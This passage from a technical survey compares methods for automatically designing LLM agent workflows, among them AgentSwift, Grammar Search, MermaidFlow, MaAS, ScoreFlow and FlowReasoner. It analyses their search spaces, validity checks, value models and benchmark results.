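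However, Liu also found that an additive formula explains 92% of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter model's scores across the 32 combinations, and that it predicts left-out combinations better than a formula with pairwise interactions. But having tools or not accounts for about 86% of the variance on its own, partly because agents without tools also had no command for submitting an answer. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about two-fifths of what remains. A search mostly has to choose among agents that already have the obvious parts, and the additive formula predicts their scores much less well. The choice may also matter less with stronger models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components.

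A shared interface guarantees that one module can read another's output, but the output may still be of little use. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, found that planners gained more from summarised memories than from raw records of past observations. The mismatch is more extreme in AgentSquare's best agent for PDDL, which combines the Generative Agents memory with a newly written reasoning module. In the code printed in the paper, the reasoning module retrieves relevant memories but leaves them out of the prompt it builds. The paper omits the code for the module's refinement step. Unless that step uses the memories, any other memory module would have worked just as well.

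### What the slots leave out

The search can't reorder the loop, add a fifth kind of module or have several agents talk to each other. The planner receives the task and feedback but no memories, so it can't look up a plan that worked before unless its own code saves past plans. The tool module picks tools from a given list, and *Mem²Evolve* (2026) notes that AgentSquare never creates new ones.

Evolution recovers some of this freedom, because a slot accepts any code with the right interface. The best ALFWorld agent has a new reasoning module that generates several lines of reasoning, picks one and then refines it. Another reasoning module could generate three answers and run a debate until two agree, returning only the final answer to the outer loop.

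New code can also depend on something the loop doesn't provide. For ScienceWorld, the meta-agent wrote a memory module with a feedback method that deletes records of failed sub-tasks. But the module's standard entry point only stores or retrieves records, so nothing in the printed code calls this method, and the advertised improvement probably never ran.

Fixed slots help with credit assignment. *MetaVideoAgent* (2026), on agents that answer questions about long videos, uses five slots and records what each module produced. The search can then trace a failure to a particular module and update it without changing the other modules' interfaces.

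### AgentSwift: modules attached to a workflow

*AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group at Tsinghua University, removes the fixed loop. It represents an agent as a workflow in AFlow's form, with optional modules for memory, tool use and planning. A search can change both the workflow and the modules, so it could add a debate between steps as well as replace the memory module.

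Each round selects a tested agent and proposes changes in three stages: swap one part for another from the library, write a new version of a part, and adjust a part in light of failures. After each stage, a learned value model scores the proposals and passes on the best. The search runs only the agent left after the third stage. Its rule for choosing the next starting agent extends AFlow's formula with a bonus for agents whose scores the value model predicted poorly.

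Li and colleagues compared the search methods with GPT-4o-mini:

| Benchmark | AFlow | AgentSquare | AgentSwift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.619 | 0.701 | 0.806 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.509 |
| MATH | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.628 |
| WebShop | 0.497 | 0.520 | 0.562 |
| M3ToolEval | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.634 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.497 | 0.553 | 0.573 |
| PDDL | 0.528 | 0.577 | 0.614 |

AgentSwift beat the strongest competitor on each benchmark by an average of 8.34%, or about 5 points. AgentSquare beat AFlow on every benchmark except MATH, the only one in the comparison without an environment to act in. This fits the idea that memory and planning modules help most in long interactions. When Li and colleagues removed one stage at a time, the ALFWorld score fell most without recombination (to 0.739), and the MATH score fell most without newly written parts (to 0.562).

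### How far to trust a predicted score

Li and colleagues cite the 60-dollar figure as a reason to predict scores rather than measure them all. How much prediction helps depends on its accuracy. Suppose a search proposes N agents whose true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and runs only the one with the highest predicted score. If r is the correlation between predicted and true scores, that agent beats the average proposal by

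$$r\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N)]$$

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables. For five proposals the expected maximum is 1.16. Running all five would gain 1.16σ for 300 dollars, while a predictor with r = 0.9 would gain about 1.05σ for a single 60-dollar run.

To train their value model, Li and colleagues first chose agents that together contain every pair of modules that can occur in the same agent. With the library of 20 modules, 25 agents can cover all 150 pairs. They then added high- and low-scoring agents, for a total of 220, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 80% of them. On held-out agents, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the true scores. The correlation for GPT-4o was 0.77 when its prompt included examples, much as in AgentSquare, and 0.06 without them.

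The test set was a tenth of the 220 agents, or only 22, so the 0.90 is uncertain. It also seems to apply to new combinations of known parts, whereas AgentSwift also uses its model to score newly written parts, a use Shang and colleagues thought unsuitable for their own predictor. When the model was trained on a different task and only 30 examples from M3ToolEval, its rank correlation on M3ToolEval was 0.45, and it explained just 5% of the variance in scores.

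The labels also cost money. Li and colleagues capped every method at 60 evaluated agents, but the cap doesn't appear to include the 220 agents labelled to train the value model. Evaluating those at 60 dollars each would cost 13,200 dollars, though GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run. The expense makes sense if many later searches reuse the value model, but the M3ToolEval result casts doubt on how far it can be reused without more labels.

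Predictors trained on graphs have the same difficulty. In *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025), Zhang, Hou and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which pass information along a workflow's edges, to predict whether a workflow would solve a given task. The networks' accuracy averaged 78% on workflows and tasks like those in training, but only 49% to 64% on workflows from a different search system. Later predictors use more than the graph. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) adds code and prompts, and *GLOW* (2025) combines a graph encoder with a language model.

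Zhang, Hou and colleagues also replaced AFlow's test runs with one of their predictors. The search ran 125 times faster, but the resulting workflows scored 0.10 lower on average. When random scores replaced the predictions, the workflows scored a further 0.11 lower, so the predictor preserved about half the benefit of running the candidates.

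## Grammar Search and MermaidFlow: languages that exclude invalid workflows

Besides predicting scores, a search can evaluate fewer bad candidates by writing workflows in a language that rules out broken ones or exposes them before they run. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a grammar that generates only workflows whose parts fit together. *MermaidFlow* (2025) describes a system that writes workflows as typed graphs and checks each one before translating it into Python.

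### A grammar of components

Singh and colleagues split four hand-designed workflows (chain of thought, self-consistency, Self-Refine and multi-agent debate) into components, which are fragments of tested code with a common interface. Each component takes the task and the previous component's list of complete answers, and returns another list of complete answers. The grammar distinguishes these lists only by whether they hold one answer or several.

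| Takes | Returns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer | A step-by-step reasoner; a reasoner with an assigned role; up to five rounds of self-criticism |
| One answer | Several answers | Five step-by-step reasoners; five reasoners with different roles |
| Several answers | One answer | Majority vote; consensus, which writes a new answer from the old ones |
| Several answers | Several answers | Two rounds of debate; self-criticism of each answer separately |

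The reasoners can also come first, when there is only a task and no answer yet. Self-criticism can't, because it needs something to criticise.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols, where each rule replaces one symbol regardless of what surrounds it. With the symbols renamed for readability, the rules of Grammar Search are:

```
Start → opener  |  opener One  |  fan-out Many
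One   → single  |  single One  |  fan-out Many
Many  → merge   |  merge One   |  parallel Many
```

`One` stands for the rest of a workflow that currently holds one answer, and `Many` for the rest of a workflow that holds several. The lower-case words are the component types. An `opener` is a single reasoner that can come first, and the other four match the rows of the table in order. Self-consistency takes two expansions and a choice of components:

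```
Start ⇒ fan-out Many ⇒ fan-out merge
      ⇒ StepByStep[5] MajorityVoter
```

Debate needs one more expansion, because the answers stay separate while the agents discuss them:

```
Start ⇒ fan-out Many ⇒ fan-out parallel Many ⇒ fan-out parallel merge
      ⇒ RoleBased[5] Debate[2] ConsensusBuilder
```

The grammar cannot generate a sequence that puts a vote after a single reasoner or ends with five answers and no way to choose between them. Once a sequence is complete, a program joins the corresponding code fragments, so the search doesn't need a meta-agent to write code.

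The rules can generate sequences of any length, but each finished workflow is a fixed chain. The grammar can't produce a debate that continues until two agents agree, because its debate component always runs two rounds and no rule includes a condition. The grammar in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) does allow such a debate because it has "if" and "while" rules. Each condition names the agent whose variables decide it. A designer could write the debate as a "while" loop whose condition, "no majority", names the agent that counts the votes.

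### How many workflows the grammar allows

The grammar works like a small finite state machine that tracks whether the workflow holds one answer or several. This makes its sequences easy to count. Let aₙ be the number of sequences of n components that end with one answer, and bₙ the number that end with several. Two components can start a workflow with one answer and two can start it with several, so a₁ = b₁ = 2. From one answer, three components keep one and two produce several. From several answers, two components merge them and two keep them separate. Therefore

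$$a_{n+1} = 3a_n + 2b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = 2a_n + 2b_n$$

Only sequences that end with one answer are complete workflows. There are 2 complete workflows with one component, 10 with two, 46 with three, 210 with four and 958 with five. If each of the nine components could follow any component, including itself, there would be 729 sequences of three, so the types exclude 94% of them.

Grammar Search draws sequences at random, runs each new one on validation questions and keeps the best. When all rules are equally likely, a third of the draws are single reasoners and only an eighth contain a debate. To test the components more evenly, Singh and colleagues used forced sampling, in which the program picks the component it has tested least and redraws until a sequence contains it. The best workflows found this way averaged 54.5% on the validation sets, against 54.0% for plain random sampling. Forced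 sampling led by less than a percentage point on each of the four sets.

Singh and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search and Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Neither improved on forced sampling. One likely reason is that 30 random draws already cover a good part of the short sequences, which leaves little room for a better search method to improve the result. Singh and colleagues expect a grammar with more components to need a more sophisticated search.

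### Random sampling compared with ADAS and AFlow

Singh and colleagues compared Grammar Search with their own runs of ADAS and AFlow. All three methods used GPT-4o-mini as the executor. ADAS and AFlow also need a meta-agent, which was GPT-4.1-mini. Grammar Search and ADAS ran for 30 iterations and AFlow for 20. Each candidate answered about 160 validation questions five times. The table shows accuracy on the test sets, with standard deviations over 8 to 30 runs. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

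| Test set | Hand-designed debate | AFlow | ADAS | Grammar Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 1.0 | 80.9 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 65.8 ± 1.1 | 65.7 ± 1.0 | 66.6 ± 1.4 | 67.2 ± 1.6 |
| AIME | 10.4 ± 1.7 | 8.6 ± 1.5 | 8.7 ± 1.3 | 11.1 ± 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.6 ± 2.5 | 42.8 ± 2.9 | 46.2 ± 2.3 | 46.6 ± 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4 ± 1.0 | 65.4 ± 0.8 | 68.5 ± 1.2 | 68.4 ± 0.7 |
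| Average | 53.6 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 55.0 |

Grammar Search beat ADAS by 0.8 points on average. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from AIME, where its 2.4-point advantage amounts to about three of the 133 problems. The standard deviations cover repeated runs of one finished workflow on the same questions, but not variation between searches or in the choice of test questions, so a second set of searches could easily reverse the order. It is safer to conclude that random sampling from nine components did about as well as a language model writing whole programs. Similarly, in neural architecture search, random search came close to a trained controller because people had chosen the search space well.

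AFlow's low scores also need to be read with caution. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, AFlow did slightly worse than a single chain-of-thought call, which scored 43.2% and 65.9%. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent in the original AFlow experiments, and the switch to GPT-4.1-mini may have hurt AFlow, which depends on the meta-agent making good edits. In the version presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Singh and colleagues added a second executor and reported that Grammar Search led on most of the benchmarks.

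The winning workflows closely resemble familiar ones. In all four searches, the winner starts with five step-by-step reasoners and moves to a debate, either directly or after self-criticism. The MATH winner then builds a consensus, so it differs from hand-designed debate only in that its reasoners have no assigned roles, and it makes 16 model calls. The GPQA winner adds self-criticism of each of the five answers before the debate and can make up to 66 calls.

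Grammar Search found its best workflow at iteration 11.5 on average, and ADAS at iteration 3. Singh and colleagues interpret the later iteration as a sign of systematic exploration, but a search that doesn't learn would also tend to find its best workflow late. If 30 candidates come from the same distribution in random order, the best appears at position 15.5 on average. The early ADAS result is more informative, because it suggests that most of the later programs brought no improvement.

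### What invalid candidates cost

In these runs, 23% of the programs that ADAS generated were invalid, meaning that they crashed or answered every validation question wrongly. Grammar Search produced none. Singh and colleagues report that it also reduced the cost of the search by about 12%, but their figures don't support that number. They put the average cost of a Grammar Search design at 8.37 dollars and that of a valid ADAS design at 10.25 dollars, a difference of 18%. An invalid ADAS design cost only 1.21 dollars, so the average over all ADAS attempts was

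$$0.77 \times 10.25 + 0.23 \times 1.21 \approx 8.17 \text{ dollars}$$

At these averages, 30 attempts cost about 245 dollars with ADAS and 251 with Grammar Search, but Grammar Search produced 30 usable designs and ADAS only 23. Including failed attempts, each usable design cost 10.61 dollars with ADAS and 21% less with Grammar Search.

Invalid programs made up 23% of the attempts but only about 3% of the cost, because a program that crashes makes few model calls. Writing the code cost only 6 cents per valid program. Most of the spending in both methods went to running workflows that worked. Guaranteed validity therefore helps a search more when the number of attempts is fixed than when the budget is fixed.

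The gain also has a ceiling. Let v be the fraction of candidates that are valid and g the fraction of valid candidates that are good. The chance that one attempt gives a good workflow is then

$$p = v\,g$$

Excluding invalid candidates raises p, the probability that an attempt produces a good workflow, from vg to g, where v is the share of candidates that are valid and g is the share of valid candidates that are good. This is the only effect unless the language also changes which valid workflows the search proposes. If g is 10%, the probability of finding a good workflow in 30 attempts is 96% when all candidates are valid, 91% when 77% are valid, and 79% when half are valid.

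How often a search produces invalid code depends heavily on the meta-agent. According to the *MermaidFlow* paper, only about half of AFlow's programs could run when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. ADAS had a 23% failure rate with GPT-4.1-mini. When Cadet and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assemble workflows from ready-made blocks in 2026, only 3% failed. These searches differed in their tasks and building blocks, so the model may not explain the whole improvement. But when 97% of candidates are already valid, a perfect grammar could raise p by only about 3%. For current meta-agents, the case for such languages depends more on whether they lead the search to better workflows or make the results easier for people to read and check.

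Singh and colleagues report that Grammar Search programs are much shorter than ADAS programs, averaging 4,392 characters compared with 8,612. A person can also read a workflow directly from its component names. The ADAS programs grew by an average of 524 characters from one iteration to the next, and the Grammar Search programs by 33. The small growth in Grammar Search mainly reflects its sampling method, since independently drawn programs would not be expected to keep getting longer.

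### MermaidFlow: checking the graph first

Mermaid is a text language for drawing diagrams. One line might declare a node and another draw an arrow from it, so a program can read the structure of a workflow without running it. MermaidFlow extends Mermaid by giving each node an input type, an output type and attributes such as a role or an instruction. The node types resemble AFlow's operators, with nodes for custom prompts, ensembles, code generation, running Python and testing code. Every graph also has a `PROBLEM` node where the task enters and a `RETURN` node where the answer leaves.

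MermaidFlow keeps a history of workflows and their scores. In each round, it picks one or two parents, and a language model writes four new graphs based on them. A second model call picks one of the four. After the checks, another call translates the chosen graph into Python, and MermaidFlow runs the code on validation questions. In one run on HumanEval, it combined a workflow that had a test node with one that had a more varied ensemble, and the new workflow had both.

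MermaidFlow defines its edits so that they should keep a valid graph valid. For example, the search may insert node v on the edge from a to b only if

$$T_{\text{out}}(a) = T_{\text{in}}(v) \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{out}}(v) = T_{\text{in}}(b)$$

Other edits change a node's attributes, delete a node, redirect an edge, replace part of a graph, or swap parts between two parents. The paper states as a lemma that the space of valid graphs is closed under all of them. If this were true, any number of edits to a valid graph would give another valid graph.

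But the condition for redirecting an edge is too weak. Take the chain `PROBLEM` → solver → reviewer → `RETURN`, where the solver and the reviewer both output a solution. Since the types match, the rule lets the search redirect the solver's outgoing edge from the reviewer to `RETURN`. The reviewer then has no input, which breaks the requirement that every node be connected. The lemma would hold if the rule also required the graph to remain connected and free of cycles.

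In practice, MermaidFlow doesn't rely on the lemma, because a language model writes the new graph and may break the rules. A program therefore checks five things:

- The graph has both a `PROBLEM` and a `RETURN` node.
- Every node lies on a path from `PROBLEM` to `RETURN`.
- Those two nodes have the interface type.
- Every other node has a recognised type.
- Every ensemble has at least two inputs.

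The standard Mermaid compiler also checks the syntax. If a graph fails, the system returns the errors to the model for another try, up to a fixed number of attempts. The pseudocode in the appendix returns the last graph even if every attempt fails. None of the five checks looks for mismatched types across an edge or for cycles, although the definition of the search space excludes both. The paper's phrase "valid by construction" is therefore too strong, and "checked after generation" would be more accurate.

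A language model translates MermaidFlow's graphs into Python, so a valid graph can also become an invalid program. The paper reports that more than 90% of MermaidFlow's workflows became valid Python, compared with 50% for AFlow. Grammar Search guarantees valid programs by joining tested fragments. A compiler that turned each node type into fixed code could remove this source of error from MermaidFlow.

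### MermaidFlow's results

The *MermaidFlow* experiments used GPT-4o-mini as both meta-agent and executor. The table gives test scores averaged over three runs, and each column's average is calculated from its four scores. MaAS assembles a different workflow for each question.

| Benchmark | ADAS | AFlow | MaAS | MermaidFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| MATH | 43.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 | 55.4 |
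| HumanEval | 84.2 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| MBPP | 77.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Average | 73.2 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 |

MermaidFlow led on all four benchmarks, though on MBPP by only 0.1 points. Its advantage over AFlow is consistent with the difference in validity, since a search that can run nearly twice as many of its programs has more to choose from. But other differences may also contribute, since MermaidFlow compares four candidates before running one and can combine two parents, while AFlow edits a single parent.

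The choice of meta-agent matters here too. With Claude 3.5 as the meta-agent and the same executor, MermaidFlow scored 93.1% on HumanEval and 93.8% on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues reported 94.7% and 93.5% for AFlow with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but these don't suggest that Mermaid still helps when the meta-agent is good at Python.

Differences in grading can change a score by more than any of these gains. A chain-of-thought call to GPT-4o-mini scored 46.4% on MATH in the *MermaidFlow* experiments and 61.7% in Singh and colleagues' experiments, apparently on the same 486 problems. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5 judge answers that didn't match the reference exactly, which probably explains much of the gap. A method's rank within one experiment is therefore more informative than a comparison of scores from different experiments.

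*MermaidFlow-CF*, a follow-up workshop paper by Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), studies constraint violations in workflows. It sorts the constraints into four groups: whether a workflow has the resources it needs, whether it can run, whether its structure is sound, and whether its steps are in a coherent causal order. Xiang, Shi and colleagues report far fewer violations and cascading failures than with AFlow, and attribute this to the Mermaid representation. Separating the effect of the language from that of the rest of the system would require running the same search and checks on Mermaid graphs and on Python programs.

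### A well-formed workflow can still be wrong

A workflow can be well formed, meaning that it obeys the rules of its language, and still give wrong answers. A MermaidFlow graph with two solvers and an ensemble passes every check even if the solvers' prompts tell the model to answer 7 to every question. Grammar Search would accept a workflow that holds a debate, takes a vote, gathers five new answers and votes again, although the last two steps may only undo the work of the first two.

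A component's code can also do less than its name suggests. In the code that Singh and colleagues print, the majority-vote component prompts a model to find the most frequent answer and copy out that solution in full, rather than counting the answers in code. If the model miscounts, the component still returns one answer, as its type requires, and the next component can't detect the error.

More detailed types could catch some of these faults. The AFlow workflow for GSM8K that could return "error" as its answer would pass a check that only requires the output to be text. A language with separate types for solutions and failure reports could force the designer to handle the failure. But no type system can determine whether a prompt will lead a model to the right answer, so the search still has to run candidates on real tasks.

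### AutoRAS and HierFlow

Sequences of symbols can also describe branching workflows. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 primitive symbols, some for actions such as reasoning or filtering out malicious instructions, and others for structure. A compiler reads them using a stack. For example, three reasoning symbols put three nodes on the stack, "group three" puts them in one group, and "ensemble" followed by "connect in sequence" sends their answers to a node that combines them. At each step, the compiler blocks any illegal symbol, such as "connect in sequence" when the stack holds only one item. A small neural network learns to generate sequences for each question, with a reward for accuracy, low cost and resistance to attack. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoRAS averaged 74.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.5% for AFlow. When the experimenters gave half the agents malicious instructions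 or corrupted information, AutoRAS's average fell to 72.1% and AFlow's to 57.3%. AutoRAS also had safety primitives and trained on reports of failures, so the grammar alone can't explain this robustness. One of the four benchmarks had only 24 programming tasks, so the averages are less precise than they look.

*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a coarse graph with a finer search over code. For each question, a language model draws a graph of subtasks, and a small tree search looks for a program for each subtask that seems uncertain enough to need one. The model can write invalid code, but HierFlow tests each program on made-up inputs before scoring it. If at least half the programs for a subtask fail, or the scores of the working ones vary too much, the model revises the graph. On MATH, the full system scored 53.7% at a cost of 2.0 cents per question. Without the graph, it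 scored 51.2% at 3.6 cents, so dividing the problem first made the code search cheaper and somewhat better. Searching for code on every subtask raised the score to 55.1%, at 2.7 cents. Over five benchmarks, HierFlow averaged 78.7% and AFlow 77.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink when subtasks depend heavily on one another, because a failure in one can force the system to redo others.

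### The limits of a vocabulary

All four systems depend on what people supply, though HierFlow's code search leaves the most room for something new. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that weak components will produce weak workflows. Their nine components include no tools, so no sequence of them can run a Python program to check a calculation, which AFlow's best workflow for GSM8K does.

They reply that anyone can add components. They added one that criticises several answers in parallel, which none of the four original workflows contained, and the best GPQA workflow the search found uses it. Adding a component also enlarges the search space. For example, a new component that runs code and can come either first or after any single answer would raise the number of three-component workflows from 46 to 84.

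Some additions would also need new types. Every component has to return complete answers, so the grammar cannot include one that writes a search query, makes a plan or solves only part of a problem. This excludes the two-search DSPy program for HotPotQA, which writes a query before it answers. Including it would require a type for queries and rules for which components can produce and use them. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model could extend the grammar, but the model would then be writing new code again, and someone would have to test each new component before the guarantee of validity covered it.

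The AutoRAS experiments give some evidence on how much a larger vocabulary helps. On 153 MMLU questions, the standard 17 primitives gave 83.0% accuracy, while a version with only direct answers and ensembles scored 77.8%. Adding a primitive for alternating between reasoning and action to the standard set raised the score to 83.7%, which is one more correct answer. Also adding loops brought it back to 83.0% and increased the cost from $0.67 to $1.09. Yue, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary needs to be rich enough rather than complete. That seems right for multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer in one call. The experiments are weaker evidence for tasks such as repairing software, where a missing tool can make every workflow in the space fail.

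## MaAS and FlowReasoner: a new workflow for each query

AutoRAS and HierFlow build a workflow for each question, while ADAS, AFlow and Grammar Search return one workflow for a whole dataset. A single workflow wastes effort when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose four in five questions need only one model call and the rest need an 18-call debate. Debating every question takes 18 calls per question, whereas choosing the right workflow for each takes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 18 = 4.4. Making one call for every question would use even fewer calls, but would fail on the hard questions.

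Questions can also need different kinds of work. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, mixes web searches with reading files, and Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, argue that no single system is best at both. If s(W, q) is the score of workflow W on query q, the possible gain is the gap between the two sides of

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_{W} s(W,q)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{W}\, \mathbb{E}_q\left[s(W,q)\right]$$

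The left side uses the best workflow for each query, and the right side uses the best single workflow for all of them. The size of the gap depends on the design space. In an unrestricted code space, a single Python program could in principle close the gap by inspecting each question and calling whichever workflow suits it. The earlier workflow that debates only when three answers differ already adapts to the query in a small way. In practice, such a program needs a good rule for choosing, and the methods in this section learn one from data. Most of the computation for the search then happens during training, and composing a workflow for a new query can take little compute.

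### MaAS: probabilities over layers of blocks

Zhang, Niu and colleagues' system, MaAS, builds a workflow in up to four layers, each of which runs one or more blocks. It starts with seven working blocks:

- step-by-step reasoning
- a debate among three agents
- a majority vote over five reasoned answers
- up to five rounds of self-criticism
- an ensemble that ranks answers from three models
- a block that writes tests for code
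- ReAct, which lets a model use tools such as web search

An eighth block, early exit, ends the workflow.

A small neural network, the controller, scores every block at each layer. Its inputs are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the query and of the blocks in earlier layers. If V_ℓ is the set of blocks in layer ℓ, the probability of workflow G for query q is

$$P(G \mid q) = \prod_{\ell} \pi_\ell\left(V_\ell \mid q, V_1, \dots, V_{\ell-1}\right)$$

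GPTSwarm's edge probabilities, by contrast, are the same for every query.

MaAS adds blocks to a layer from highest score to lowest until their total score exceeds 0.3. A block that scores 0.35 therefore runs alone, while two that score 0.20 and 0.15 run together. As the paper states it, this rule always gives the same workflow for the same scores. Training needs several different workflows per query, so the software presumably draws blocks at random. In two easy examples from the paper, the probabilities of exiting at the second layer were 0.37 and 0.47.

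Training maximises the expected score U minus a penalty for the cost C:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; G\sim P(G\mid q)}\left[\,U(G;q,a) - \lambda\, C(G;q)\,\right]$$

Here a is the correct answer and λ sets the importance of cost. For each training query, MaAS runs four sampled workflows and gives each a weight:

$$m_k = \frac{u_k}{\sum_i u_i} - \lambda\,\frac{c_k}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where u_k is the score of workflow k and c_k is its token cost. The update makes workflows with higher weights more likely. Suppose two of the four answer correctly and account for 10% and 40% of the total cost, and the two that fail account for 20% and 30%. With λ = 0.01, the weights are 0.499, 0.496, −0.002 and −0.003, so correctness dominates. If all four succeed, only cost separates them, which is how easy questions teach the controller to be frugal. If all four score exactly zero, the formula divides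 by zero, so the software must treat that case separately.

After a run, MaAS also has a language model revise the blocks by changing their prompts, temperature or internal steps. The library can therefore change from its original version, but the controller still chooses among named blocks.

### What MaAS gained

With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, MaAS averaged 83.6% over five mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow and 77.9% for a single call. In this comparison, AFlow's meta-agent was also GPT-4o-mini rather than Claude. The costs below are for MATH, whose test set had 486 problems.

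| Method | Training cost | Cost of the test run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed debate | none | $6.76 | 48.5% |
| GPTSwarm | $7.02 | $0.93 | 47.9% |
| AFlow | $22.50 | $1.66 | 51.3% |
| MaAS | $3.38 | $0.42 | 51.8% |

MaAS solved about three more problems than AFlow, a difference well within the sampling error, but it cost a quarter as much to run. Removing the cost penalty raised MaAS's cost per question by 49% on MATH and 37% on HumanEval, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing early exit raised the cost per question by 21% on MATH and 65% on HumanEval.

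The accuracy gains depended more on revising the blocks. Without those revisions, MaAS scored 48.2% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval, below AFlow's 51.3% and 90.9%. In these experiments, a controller that picked among unrevised blocks therefore saved money but did not beat AFlow's fixed workflow.

MaAS scored 20.7% on GAIA, compared with 16.3% for both GPTSwarm and AgentSquare and 8.0% for AFlow. Zhang, Niu and colleagues attribute MaAS's lead to its ability to build different systems for different tasks. Tools may explain part of the gap with AFlow, because MaAS's ReAct block includes web search and AFlow's standard operators don't.

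### ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner: models that write the workflow

A trained model can also write each workflow as a program. *ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to read a problem and write Python that calls AFlow-style operators. For each training problem, the model writes eight workflows, and GPT-4o-mini executes them. The model then trains on pairs of these workflows, learning to prefer the one that scored better. This process runs for three rounds, with the model writing new workflows in each.

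The training method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output in a pair relative to the other. Let r = β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and a reference copy assign to a workflow, and β is a constant. If the better workflow scores s_w and the worse one s_l, ScoreFlow minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(s_w\, r_w - (1 - s_l)\, r_l\right)\right]$$

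where σ is the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the factors s_w and 1 − s_l. ScoreFlow also samples pairs in proportion to (s_w − s_l)³, so a pair scoring 1 and 0 appears 27 times as often as a pair scoring 2/3 and 1/3. This reduces the influence of pairs whose order may be due to luck. If all eight workflows for a problem score the same, there are no pairs and the problem teaches nothing.

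ScoreFlow averaged 85.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for AFlow. The 8.2% gain that the paper highlights appears to be over the average baseline, since the lead over AFlow is 4.7 points. The training method mattered about as much as writing a workflow for each query. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the same model only to imitate good workflows, it averaged 81.1%, and ordinary DPO raised the average to 83.2%.

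*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in two stages to write workflows as programs. In the first stage, the models learned from about 1,400 examples in which DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, designed workflows over several rounds with feedback from running them. The second stage used reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several outputs for the same query and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combined the share of tests passed with measures of the program's complexity and diversity.

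Training guides FlowReasoner's search, but the method still runs ten rounds of revision for each new query and tests each workflow three times, so one query can take 30 workflow runs. It also needs a source of feedback for every query, which is why Gao, Liu and colleagues restricted it to programming tasks with test cases. If the same tests guide the revisions and grade the final answer, FlowReasoner's scores are not comparable with those of methods that use the tests only for grading.

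The 14-billion-parameter FlowReasoner scored 81.9% overall on three programming benchmarks, five points above MaAS. But it used o1-mini as its executor, while MaAS kept its original configuration with GPT-4o-mini. The paper also gives results for FlowReasoner with GPT-4o-mini:

| Benchmark | MaAS | FlowReasoner, GPT-4o-mini | FlowReasoner, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.5 |
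| HumanEval | 95.4 | 94.5 | 97.3 |
| MBPP | 84.2 | 82.3 | 92.2 |

With similar executors, MaAS led on all three. FlowReasoner was trained with o1-mini, so the switch may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the five-point lead is not evidence that writing code beats choosing blocks. Compared with training on R1's examples alone, reinforcement learning added 1.6 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger.

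### What the representation does to learning

Among dynamic methods, Yue and colleagues distinguish those that select a structure, as MaAS does, from those that generate one, as ScoreFlow does.

Selection is easier to learn because the controller only has to learn which blocks suit which queries. On MATH, it did so from 119 training questions. If MaAS's scores sum to 1, three blocks are always enough to pass the 0.3 threshold, so a layer holds at most three of the seven working blocks. With one to four layers, about 16 million workflows are possible. All of them should run, because the blocks share an interface and the controller can't connect them incorrectly, though a faulty revision could still break a block.

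A model that writes workflows as code has to get every line right. If each token in a 300-token program independently has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, only 74% of programs will run. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that untrained open models often wrote faulty workflows without an example to start from, which explains why FlowReasoner trains on R1's programs first. Credit assignment is also harder, because training has to use one score to judge hundreds of token choices rather than a few choices of block. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest this is why PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged only 81.3% in their system, barely more than imitation.

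Because FlowReasoner writes code, it can produce control flow that no block contains. For a task about generating and plotting traffic data, it wrote a loop that tests a program, has a model analyse any error, adds the analysis to the prompt and tries again. MaAS can do this only if a block already includes such a loop. *OOPMAS* (2026) also generates the agents that its program coordinates, each with its own prompt, tools, model and memory of the conversation.

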